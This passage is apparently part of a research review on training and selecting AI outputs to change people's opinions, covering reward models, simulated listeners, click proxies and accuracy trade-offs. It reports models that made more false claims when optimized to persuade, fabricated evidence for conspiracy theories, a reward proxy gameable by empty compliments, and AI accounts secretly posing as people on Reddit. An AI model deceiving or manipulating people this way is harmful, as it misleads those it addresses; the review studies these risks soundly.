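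Some of the 2.32 pp may also come from GPT-4o's general ability rather than the opinion data. GPT-4o is much more capable than Llama-3.1-8B, and even without special training it might notice which of 12 drafts is confused or dull. No group in the study received replies chosen by an untrained GPT-4o, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model's general ability from the effect of its training on opinion change. In the Reddit study by Chen and colleagues, untrained models were little better than chance at recognizing replies that had changed people's minds, which suggests that the training mattered. But a judge can reject a bad draft without recognizing subtle differences in persuasiveness.

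### Why commercial models gained less

On commercial models, the reward model made no detectable difference in the second study (−0.08 pp) and added 0.80 pp in the third. The precision-weighted average is 0.63 pp, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 1.05 pp. The two results don't really conflict, because the second study's interval, from −1.05 to 0.88 pp, includes the third study's estimate. That interval is wide because far fewer people talked with commercial models in the second study than in the third.

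The increase from 12 to 20 drafts can't explain much of the difference between the studies. As with ads, the gain from choosing among replies at each turn is τ × ρ × m(k), where τ is the spread of true effects among the drafts and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and those effects. Going from 12 to 20 drafts raises m(k) from 1.63 to 1.87, which would increase the gain by only 15%.

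Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less because their drafts are more alike. Developers train these models extensively to give consistent answers, and if all 20 drafts make the same argument in slightly different words, it hardly matters which one the person receives. Less variety reduces the gain by lowering τ, and it also lowers ρ because the remaining differences are harder for the reward model to detect. If the gains from seven turns add up, 2.32 pp is about 0.33 pp per turn, and the formula gives a τ × ρ of 0.2 pp for the Llama models. The same calculation gives 0.06 pp for the third study.

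Another possibility is that the open-source models had more room to improve. The researchers started with the raw Llama models rather than Meta's own chat versions and trained them on 100,000 ordinary conversations, which is much less training than a commercial developer would do. Some of the 2.32 pp may therefore be an improvement in general quality that commercial models already had.

It is less likely that the best models had run out of room to improve, because in the third study GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o were the most persuasive models to begin with and also gained the most. The differences between models are noisy, however. All of these models date from May 2025 or earlier, and a newer model's gain would depend on how much its drafts vary.

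Ordinary product updates can increase a model's persuasiveness more than training it to persuade. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe both are the same size. Whatever OpenAI changed between the two versions produced more than four times the gain from the reward model in the same study.

### Is the measured gain a lower bound?

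Hackenburg and colleagues call the gain they measured from their reward model a likely lower bound, because their design reduced the variety among the drafts it could pick from. In most conversations, they instructed the language model to use one of eight strategies, chosen at random, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or giving information. All the drafts at a given turn followed the same strategy, so if the instructions called for stories, the reward model could pick the best story but couldn't switch to a statistic. The researchers designed it this way to find out what the reward model adds beyond the choice of strategy.

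This makes sense if the alternative is a strategy chosen at random. Compared with a plain instruction to be persuasive, the information strategy added 2.29 percentage points, while listening at length before arguing subtracted 1.53. Because the strategies differed this much, a reward model that could choose among them would have more room to increase persuasion.

But someone who wants to persuade people wouldn't choose a strategy at random. A paragraph of instructions telling the model to give information adds about 2.0 pp over the average strategy. That is roughly as much as the reward model added to the Llama models and three times what it added to commercial ones. A reward model free to choose among strategies might mostly learn to pick the informative reply. Its total gain would be larger, but part of that gain would be available without any training. So training could add less than the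 2.32 pp when the instructions are already good.

### What a reward model learns from conversations

The first study randomly assigned people to issues, models and strategies, but not to individual replies, which depended on what the person had just written. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, illustrate the problem with an experiment on rudeness. A therapist and an internet troll are both assigned to a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll replies with an insult and the conversation escalates, so a comparison of civil and uncivil conversations is partly a comparison of therapists and trolls.

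A reward model can make the same mistake. Suppose a chatbot tends to write "I'm glad we agree on that" to people who are already changing their minds. Conversations with this phrase will end in large opinion shifts, so the reward model may score it highly even if it persuades nobody. The score then partly reflects how easy the person was to persuade, not just how persuasive the text was. As a result, the system will sometimes send the phrase instead of a good argument.

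The data offers some protection against this. A language model generates its words partly at random, and its only information about a person comes from the conversation and its instructions. If two people have had exactly the same conversation so far with the same model and instructions, chance alone determines which reply each gets next, as in a randomized experiment. A reward model that fully accounted for the conversation so far would therefore avoid confounding.

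Conversations soon diverge, so the reward model has to compare replies from conversations that are similar but not identical, and it may not account for signs that one person was already starting to change their mind. Fresh and Shin point out more generally that randomizing the chatbot is not enough to estimate the effect of a single message. The researcher also has to either make assumptions about which conversations are comparable or intervene on the messages themselves. For example, an experimenter could pick a new strategy at random for every turn, so that the type of reply didn't depend on the person.

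Confounding in the training data cannot have inflated the 2.32 pp gain, because the later studies randomly assigned people to the same system with or without the reward model and compared their opinions afterwards. Fresh and Shin call this a policy effect, meaning the effect of using one set of rules for replying instead of another, and random assignment is enough to measure it. Confounding could only make the reward model worse at choosing replies. If it did, cleaner data would produce a larger gain.

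Confounding matters more when the goal is to learn which features of the chosen replies work, and large language models are not reliable tools for learning this. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, tested this with political arguments that differed in humility, meaning how far the writer admitted uncertainty and respected the other side. Some participants wrote arguments, and others edited them to change only their humility. With 6,994 evaluations of 1,830 texts, the researchers could estimate the effect of humility directly. They then built misleading datasets from the same texts, in which respectful arguments got better scores and also had a different chance of being included, and checked which statistical methods could still estimate the effect correctly.

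Methods based on language models failed, while simple word counts came much closer. The language models had learned to recognize humility, so the methods couldn't find humble and arrogant texts that were otherwise alike. Participants judged the texts rather than reporting changed opinions, and a reward model does a different job from these methods. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that whatever a reward model scores highly is what persuades people.

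### A smaller experiment with the opposite ranking

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning made a language model more persuasive, but further training on people's reactions added nothing. They recruited 835 Americans and tested each on ten issues, such as statehood for Washington, DC and whether to keep the penny. For each issue, participants rated their agreement with a statement, read a text about it for at least 45 seconds without being able to reply, and rated their agreement again.

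The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. The control group read neutral texts, and another group read persuasive texts from GPT-4. The other three groups read texts from successive versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the first version on other material, fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments to make the second, and then added preference optimization to make the third. In preference optimization, a model sees pairs of texts and becomes more likely to write something like the better one. Unlike best-of-k selection, this method changes the model that writes the text. Every persuasive text was tailored to its reader.

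On the study's agreement scale, opinions moved by an average of 0.056 in the control group, 0.103 with the first version of the model, 0.178 with the fine-tuned version and 0.185 after preference optimization. The fine-tuned version moved opinions 0.30 standard deviations more than the first (p = 0.006). Preference optimization added 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

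These figures are effects divided by the spread of people's opinion changes, after averaging each person's changes over ten issues, rather than by the usual spread of opinion. Averaging cancels much of the noise, which shrinks the spread and makes the same effect look larger. If a person's changes on different issues were unrelated, the 0.30 would correspond to about 0.1 for a single issue. The reward model's 2.32 pp is about 0.15 on a comparable single-issue basis, so the 0.30 doesn't show that fine-tuning worked better here than the reward model did in Britain.

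The experiment's most worrying weakness is that the texts from GPT-4 moved opinion no more than the neutral texts did (0.055 and 0.056), although GPT-4 had instructions to persuade and information about the reader. In the British experiments, a single written message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 pp. There may have been a fault in the instructions, the tailoring or the measurement, which could also have affected the other groups.

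The researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance, which they call an oversight, but they say they settled on it before collecting data. The data violated the planned analysis's assumptions, so they added another analysis after seeing the results. The added analysis allows a text's effect to depend on the reader's initial opinion, and in it the preference-optimized model ranks below the fine-tuned model at low, medium and high starting points. This ranking is hard to reconcile with the two groups' nearly identical averages.

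The sample was also too small to rule out a useful gain from preference optimization. With about 175 people per group, the 95% interval around the estimated gain of 0.03 runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24. A gain at the upper end would be most of the size of the gain that fine-tuning appeared to add. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that finding no significant difference doesn't show that the two versions are equally persuasive.

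### Why the two experiments disagree

The results conflict less than they appear to, because the two teams chose their fine-tuning examples differently. Hackenburg and colleagues chose examples by how far they had moved people's opinions. Dalmiere and colleagues took arguments from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic and apparently trained on them whether or not they had persuaded anyone. Their model may have improved because fine-tuning taught it to write a focused argument, which its training on other material had not. The models in Hackenburg's experiment already held competent conversations and had instructions to persuade, so they had less to learn by imitation.

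Only the preference optimization stage used measured opinion change, so it is the relevant test, and it produced no gain. The likely reason is noisy data. The researchers compared two arguments for the same claim and called one the winner if its reader's rating had risen by over 2 points more than the other's. Each score came from very few ratings. Keeping only pairs with large gaps doesn't remove the noise, because luck is one of the main causes of large gaps. Many of the "winning" arguments were probably no better than the losing ones.

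The preference pairs also came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning examples. The model had already trained on those arguments ten times, so there may have been little left to learn from them. The researchers also chose the training settings by having another language model judge whether the resulting texts were coherent, not whether they were persuasive. The British reward model learned from 56,283 conversations and could be used about seven times in each new one, whereas the model in Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment wrote only one text per issue.

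This reading fits the results of both experiments. Copying a small number of apparently successful conversations or arguments gains little, because most of them succeeded by luck. A model that learns from tens of thousands of outcomes, including the failures, can find a weak pattern in the noise. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this. Training the same model separately with each method on the same large dataset would be a better test.

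### Training the writer instead of choosing its drafts

Best-of-k selection can only choose among the drafts a model writes, so if an especially good reply appears once in a thousand attempts, 12 or 20 drafts will rarely include it. Full reinforcement learning could go further by repeatedly scoring the model's replies and updating the model to write more of the high-scoring kind, so that replies that were once rare become common.

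Neither experiment trained a language model on measured opinion change. Dalmiere and colleagues mention a 2022 dialogue system trained with reinforcement learning, but its reward combined persuasion with emotion, politeness, coherence and a penalty for repetition. That differs from rewarding a model for changing the opinions of people randomly assigned to receive its messages.

Reinforcement learning would also depend more on the reward model's accuracy. When a system chooses among 12 ordinary drafts, a mistake by the reward model usually does little harm, because all the drafts are reasonable. A model trained for thousands of rounds to raise its predicted score may learn to produce strange replies that the reward model overrates, such as repeated variations on "I'm glad we agree". Its score would then keep rising while its effect on people stayed the same or fell.

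The remedy is to keep testing the model on new people, which requires many conversations. If opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjustment, it takes about 7,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1 pp difference between two versions of a model. Ten rounds of training with a test after each would therefore take about 70,000 conversations, nearly as many as there were participants in the three British studies, not counting any conversations used to retrain the reward model.

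## Can clicks, ratings or simulated people replace human survey respondents?

Signals such as clicks, ratings and simulated respondents are attractive mainly because they cost less than surveying people. They can help narrow down a list of messages, but none that researchers have tried reliably measures how much a message changes opinion.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d percentage points between two messages at the usual significance threshold, a researcher needs about 15.7 × σ²/d² people per message, where σ is the standard deviation of opinions after adjusting for people's earlier answers. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where the 2 reflects the noise in both averages, 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. If σ is 15 points, detecting a difference of 1 percentage point takes about 3,500 people per message, or the total of 7,000 mentioned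 earlier. Without the adjustment, σ might be 25 points and the total nearly 20,000.

At an assumed $2 per person, the 7,000-person test costs $14,000. Detecting a difference of 0.3 percentage points, the spread of true effects among the 2020 presidential ads, would take 78,000 people and cost over $150,000. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every reply the model generates, so paying people for every score is hardly practical.

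### Training against simulated people

To avoid the cost, a second language model can stand in for the person. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to persuade a larger Llama model that stayed fixed. The larger model rated its position on a claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the smaller model's reward was the change in that rating in the intended direction.

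Over three rounds of argument, training raised the average shift from 0.21 to 0.38 points. With only one message, even the trained persuader moved its listener just 0.03 points. Some of the gain carried over to listeners it had not trained against. The three-round shift rose from 1.34 to 1.67 points with a Mistral model, but only from 0.80 to 0.86 with a Qwen model. Cheng and You take this as a sign that the persuader did not merely exploit its training partner. The choice of listener mattered far more than the training. The untrained persuader moved Mistral over six times as far as it moved Llama, the training partner, so a result with one simulated person is a poor predictor of the result with another, let alone with a human.

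In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) used a more elaborate reward. They instructed a Qwen model, acting as the listener, to start out opposed to a claim. After each reply, they asked it how much it agreed with the claim and with its opposite, because language models sometimes agree with both. The reward was the shift in net agreement as a share of the shift still possible, so moving the listener from 80% to 90% agreement earned as much as moving it from 0% to 50%.

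Each persuader had one version trained with plain reinforcement learning and another, ToMAP, that also listed likely objections and received estimates of how much the listener agreed with each one. The next table shows the average shift in agreement, in points on a 0–100 scale, after the persuader and listener had each taken three turns.

| Persuader | Qwen listener (used in training) | Llama listener | Phi-4 listener |
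|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen, plain reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen, ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama, plain reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama, ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

The Llama persuader's gains carried over to both new listeners. The Qwen persuader did worse against Phi-4 after plain reinforcement learning than with no training. Its arguments also became more repetitive late in training, and in ten-turn conversations it finished only about 1 point ahead of the untrained model.

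Neither study tested its persuaders on people. Cheng and You had 45 people judge whether the listener's changes of position in 149 transcripts were reasonable. Han and colleagues had experts read 100 conversations and infer the listener's final position, and the experts were right 78% of the time. These checks show that the simulated listeners reacted sensibly, but a person can agree that a listener should have been convinced without being convinced themselves. Stanford University (2025) also reports that simulated people often give less varied or more sycophantic answers than real people, and a listener that agrees too readily will reward weak arguments.

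### Predicting experiments instead of running them

A language model could also forecast which message will persuade people most. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate how representative samples of Americans would answer in 70 survey experiments. The effects they predicted by comparing simulated answers across conditions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations stayed high for studies that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering results. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, but this matters little for choosing messages, which depends only on the ranking.

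Choosing among similar messages is probably harder than the 0.85 correlation suggests. The 70 experiments tested very different things, so a model can get a high correlation by separating treatments that obviously work from those that obviously don't. Twenty ads for the same candidate differ much less. In 15 megastudies, which typically compare many treatments for the same outcome, the correlation was lower, about the same as for pooled expert forecasts. Matching experts may not help much, because campaign professionals are bad at predicting which messages will persuade.

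Two other studies suggest that models predict the direction of an effect better than its size. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with more difficulty on complex social issues. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* that models recovered the direction of the human effects in three foreign-policy experiments but could misjudge their size. They recommend using simulation to choose which treatments to test on people.

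Simulated answers can also look realistic but give the wrong effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models predict the answers of 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 climate interventions. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regressions fitted to human data. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were wrong by about 9 pp on average, twice the regressions' error. Much of this error came from predictions of what people would do, which were worse than predictions of what they would believe. An error of 9 pp is much too large when the goal is to detect a difference of 1 pp, though the models were small and are now old, so current ones may do better.

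Simulated samples could be especially misleading for microtargeting. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers nearly universal. A campaign that relied on them might pay for separate messages when one would be enough.

Training on human answers makes simulations more realistic. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, and their best model matched the distribution of answers in new studies 36% better. However, Li and Ji found that this kind of realism is a poor guide to effects.

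A safer approach is to have a model predict each participant's answer, then use the real answers to correct the predictions. Bad predictions waste effort but don't bias the result. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when this improves precision. The savings could be modest. If the predictions explain 10% of the variation that people's earlier answers leave unexplained, the 7,000-person test still needs about 6,300 people.

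### Likes, clicks and stated preferences

Social media provides human reactions in large numbers. For *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2025), Singh, Singla and colleagues collected about 1.57 million pairs of company tweets. The tweets in each pair usually came from the same account within 45 days and had similar meanings, but one got far more likes. GPT-4o picked the better-liked tweet 57.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on this kind of data was right 78.8% of the time.

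Singh and colleagues conclude that most models are barely better than chance at judging persuasiveness but much better at writing persuasive text. Both could be true, since improving a weak tweet may be easier than telling which of two similar tweets did better. But the writing scores came mainly from another language model trained to predict likes, so the evidence that models write well is weaker than the evidence that they judge badly.

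Meta has gone further and used full reinforcement learning on clicks. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used past Facebook ads in which advertisers had varied only the text to train a reward model that predicted which version got more clicks per view. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to write text that scored well. For ten weeks, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers a writing tool based either on this model or on one trained to imitate chosen ads. The new model raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7% (95% interval roughly 1% to 13%).

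This shows that reinforcement learning on human reactions can work outside a laboratory, at least when there is plenty of data. Thousands of people saw each ad text, so the scores were far less noisy than those from the British conversations. But clicks are only a proxy for purchases, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, and an even worse proxy for opinion change. Purchases themselves are so rare that they make a much noisier signal than clicks.

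People's stated ad preferences don't reliably predict engagement either. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues tested ads for a travel article in a survey of 800 people and live on Meta's platforms. In the survey, men, women and young adults all preferred the unpersonalized version and said they would be most likely to engage with it, but it did no better than the others on the platforms. Adults over 55 thought their peers would prefer an ad styled for their age, but that ad significantly reduced engagement.

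Each live version reached only about 500 to 800 people in each group, too few to detect modest differences. Meta's software also chose who saw each ad within its assigned audience, so exposure was not fully random. In a separate test, adding text written for women to an image-only ad cut the proportion of men in the audience from 63% to 54%. A model trained on clicks could therefore succeed by attracting people who click a lot. The experiment's survey measured preferences and its live test counted likes, comments and other interactions, so it is not evidence against using randomized opinion outcomes.

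### The Reddit experiment

Users of Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum award a "delta" to replies that change their view. A delta is closer to opinion change than a click is. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used accounts run partly by AI to comment on 1,061 posts without telling users. *Can AI Change Your View?* reports that they randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions.

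In the generic condition, language models received only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their posting history. In the third condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on earlier comments that had won deltas. The system always drafted 16 replies, and a language model picked one through a knockout tournament.

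After excluding deleted posts, the researchers had 478 left. Personalized comments earned deltas 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and the fine-tuned model's comments 9% (95% interval 5% to 14%). Ordinary human comments earned them 3% of the time, but that comparison is less reliable because people were not randomly assigned posts to reply to.

Fine-tuning on successful comments apparently worked worse than no fine-tuning, though the comparison is imperfect because the generic and personalized replies came from a mix of three models and the fine-tuned replies came only from GPT-4o. Fine-tuning could plausibly have hurt, because many of the winning examples probably succeeded by luck, as in the British fine-tuning, and they came from a community whose comments seldom win. A model that learns to write like that community may lose some of its advantage over the community's members.

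The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher read every comment before it was posted, but the team told the forum's moderators only afterwards. The moderators objected that users had never agreed to take part, that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and that some accounts had invented identities, including that of a sexual assault survivor. After a public outcry, the researchers abandoned formal publication. Paid survey respondents, unlike the forum's users, have agreed to be in a study.

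### When a proxy is optimized too hard

A weak proxy limits the gain from selection even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the true effects of a model's drafts have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point (pp), and the proxy has a correlation of 0.3 with them. Choosing the best of 20 drafts by their true effects would gain 1.87 pp, but choosing by the proxy would gain only 0.56 pp. With 1,000 drafts, choosing by the proxy would still gain only 0.97 pp.

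This assumes that the correlation still holds for the highest-scoring drafts, but optimization can favor replies unlike any in the data. Imagine that a conversation moves opinion by 4 pp without compliments, 4.75 pp with one and 5 pp with two. A simple reward model trained on these conversations would add about 0.5 pp to its prediction for each compliment. But further compliments sound insincere, so the true effect falls to 4 pp with four compliments and 1 pp with six. The reward model would still predict 7 pp for six, and a language model trained to maximize its score would keep adding more.

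Some of the experiments ran into milder versions of this problem. Meta's model tended to write ads that were too long until the researchers penalized length. Li and Ji measured the problem directly when choosing prompts for their simulations. Giving the model examples from similar respondents reproduced individual answers best, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. In one case, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. A prompt that had the models reason through a psychological theory improved the estimates in eight of nine combinations, but a researcher selecting for realism would often have rejected it.

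Developers can reduce the risk by penalizing a model for moving too far from its original behavior, as both Meta and Han and colleagues did. This keeps the model's output closer to text that the proxy can score reliably, but also limits how much the model can improve.

Proxies are safer for screening messages before a human test than for replacing the test. Suppose a campaign has 100 ads like those in the 2020 presidential race and can pay for 20,000 respondents. Testing ten random ads and using the best one gains 0.26 pp, as calculated earlier. If a proxy with a correlation of 0.3 is used to pick the ten instead, they are on average about 0.16 pp more persuasive than the full set, and the human test adds another 0.24 pp, for a total of 0.40 pp. If the proxy has no correlation with persuasion, the campaign still gains 0.26 pp from the human test.

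## How does optimization change what a model says, and is it accurate?

The more persuasive models in the British experiments made more factual claims, and in many cases a smaller share of those claims was true. Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. These include a figure for the yearly cost of free buses, but not the opinion that buses should be free.

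### Counting and checking claims

The researchers had GPT-4o extract every such claim from 668,823 messages, which yielded 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations. A web-search version of GPT-4o then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The average score was 77, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

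To check the method, two professional fact-checkers counted and scored the claims in 198 messages. Their averages correlated at 0.87 with the model's counts and 0.84 with its accuracy scores. This is good agreement, but the test was easier than the real task because the researchers chose messages that ranged evenly from no claims to ten and from completely false to completely true, and extremes are easy to tell apart. All the messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so agreement could be lower for other models.

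### More claims, more persuasion

The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions, and the one to give facts and evidence worked best. It produced a persuasive effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The other six told the model to tell stories, make moral appeals, listen, point out that other people agree, argue as British politicians do in Parliament, or pick freely among all the strategies. The second-best instruction beat the plain one by only 1.4 pp, and moral appeals did worse than the plain one.

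The instruction to give facts also produced the most claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under this instruction, compared with fewer than 10 under the others. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38 pp). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were so few instructions to compare.

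The experiment assigned instructions to models at random, so it shows that telling a model to give facts makes it both more persuasive and more factual in style. It doesn't show that the extra claims caused the extra persuasion, because the same instruction may also have made the messages longer, more confident or more relevant to the issue.

This limit also applies to the study's broadest estimate, which covers differences in model, training and personalization as well as instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted the number of claims in each experimental condition, then tested how well that number accounted for people's opinions. It accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among models that had their developers' own conversational training, such as GPT-4o. These percentages exclude the much larger differences between people.

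The number of claims explains less of the reward model's effect. When the reward model chose the replies, the open-source models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, that would add about 0.35 pp, or 15% of the measured gain of 2.32 pp. Most of the gain must have come from something else, unless the claims in the chosen replies were unusually persuasive. Participants rated these conversations 3.3 points more informative on a 100-point scale, so the reward model may have picked replies whose claims were more useful as well as more numerous.

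A later experiment changed the amount of information more directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some people to talk with models that had to write short messages at human speed. The average message shrank from 294 words to 55, and the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, enough to erase the models' advantage over expert humans. Participants' ratings of learning and argument strength fell by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood.

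The persuasive effect therefore fell by about 0.17 pp for each of the 25 claims lost, little more than half the earlier figure. Later claims may add less than early ones, though the studies also used different models and participants. The restriction also changed the length and timing of messages, so it still does not isolate the effect of information density. In an analysis that included both measures, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

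The reason more claims would help is unclear from the data. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents. If so, irrelevant facts would work nearly as well as relevant ones.

### The cost in accuracy

The reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points (95% interval 1.31 to 3.13) in the open-source models and had no detectable effect on accuracy in the commercial models. Supervised fine-tuning, which had not made models detectably more persuasive, raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points. The fine-tuned models made slightly more claims than before, so making more claims doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. Their training examples came from the stronger models in the first study,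 and the fine-tuned models may have learned to imitate those models' more accurate claims.

Instructions to give facts had a much larger cost, as the next table shows.

| Model | Study | Accurate claims when told to give facts | Accurate claims under other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4o made about 25 claims per conversation when instructed to give facts and about 10 otherwise. Using these round figures, the instruction roughly doubled the number of true claims per conversation, from 8 to 16, and roughly quadrupled the number of false ones, from about 2 to 9.

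GPT-4.5 scored 16 points higher on accuracy in the third study than in the second under the same instruction, a difference as large as the effect of the instruction itself. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than any single accuracy figure. More specific claims may also be harder to confirm by searching the web, which could make fact-heavy conversations look somewhat less accurate than they are.

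Inaccuracy was greatest in conditions that combined several methods of increasing persuasion. In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be most persuasive, models made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across conditions. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

However, among open-source models that had all received the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy appeared among commercial models, whose training differs in ways the developers don't disclose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the second study, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate,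 about 13 points more than for GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older.

### Does falsehood itself persuade?

These results could arise because false claims are especially persuasive, or because models make more mistakes when they produce more claims. To find out, the researchers told the larger Llama model in one condition to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 pp higher than under the ordinary instruction to give facts, but its persuasive effect was 0.73 pp lower, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.157). The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1.7 to 0.3 pp, so telling this model to fabricate made it little more persuasive, if at all.

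This is weak evidence about falsehood, because the model barely changed its behavior. Even at ten claims per conversation, an increase of 2.51 percentage points adds only about one false claim in every four conversations. A model that followed the instruction fully might have produced a different result.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether more inaccurate claims went with larger opinion changes across all their conditions, controlling statistically for the total number of claims. They found no significant advantage for inaccuracy in any study. This analysis is correlational because the researchers did not assign models to make a given number of false claims.

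False claims don't seem to persuade people any less than true ones. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%, as we would expect if false claims also persuade people. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked as closely as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

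### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In British policy debates, a model can usually argue either side using true facts. Doing so is harder when the claim itself is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans for *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against the theory. Automated fact-checks classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

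In the first, second and fourth experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The third used the same GPT-4o model as the second, but with instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The next table shows how many points belief moved on the 100-point scale and what share of the claims in favor of the theory were false. A claim counts as false here if it scored below 40 out of 100.

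| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

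These are changes from before to after a conversation. Costello and colleagues left out a control group because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change among people who discussed something unrelated.

Models allowed to invent evidence raised belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as they lowered it. In the first experiment, however, arguments against a theory were more likely to cause large shifts in belief. They moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favor. Yet people in that experiment rated the arguments in favor as stronger and more informative.

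The instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief by about 60%, while the fall in belief hardly changed. In 15% of conversations, GPT-4o stopped trying to promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the others, promotion was still 64% as effective as it had been without the instruction. By a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the 60% reduction, and the conversations where GPT-4o stopped promoting the theory account for the rest.

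The second and third experiments recruited participants separately, so this comparison is not randomized. Participants in the third were about 11 years younger on average. But arguments against the theories worked about equally well in both experiments, which suggests the two groups were similarly open to persuasion.

The fourth experiment also tested GPT-5.2. Without any special instruction, it agreed to promote a theory in only 21% of conversations, and belief fell by an average of 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this use, although the other three models show that many had not done so.

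In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After arguments against a theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After arguments in favor from Claude or Grok, it rose by less than 9 points, which might be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they believe, though nobody in the experiment posted anything.

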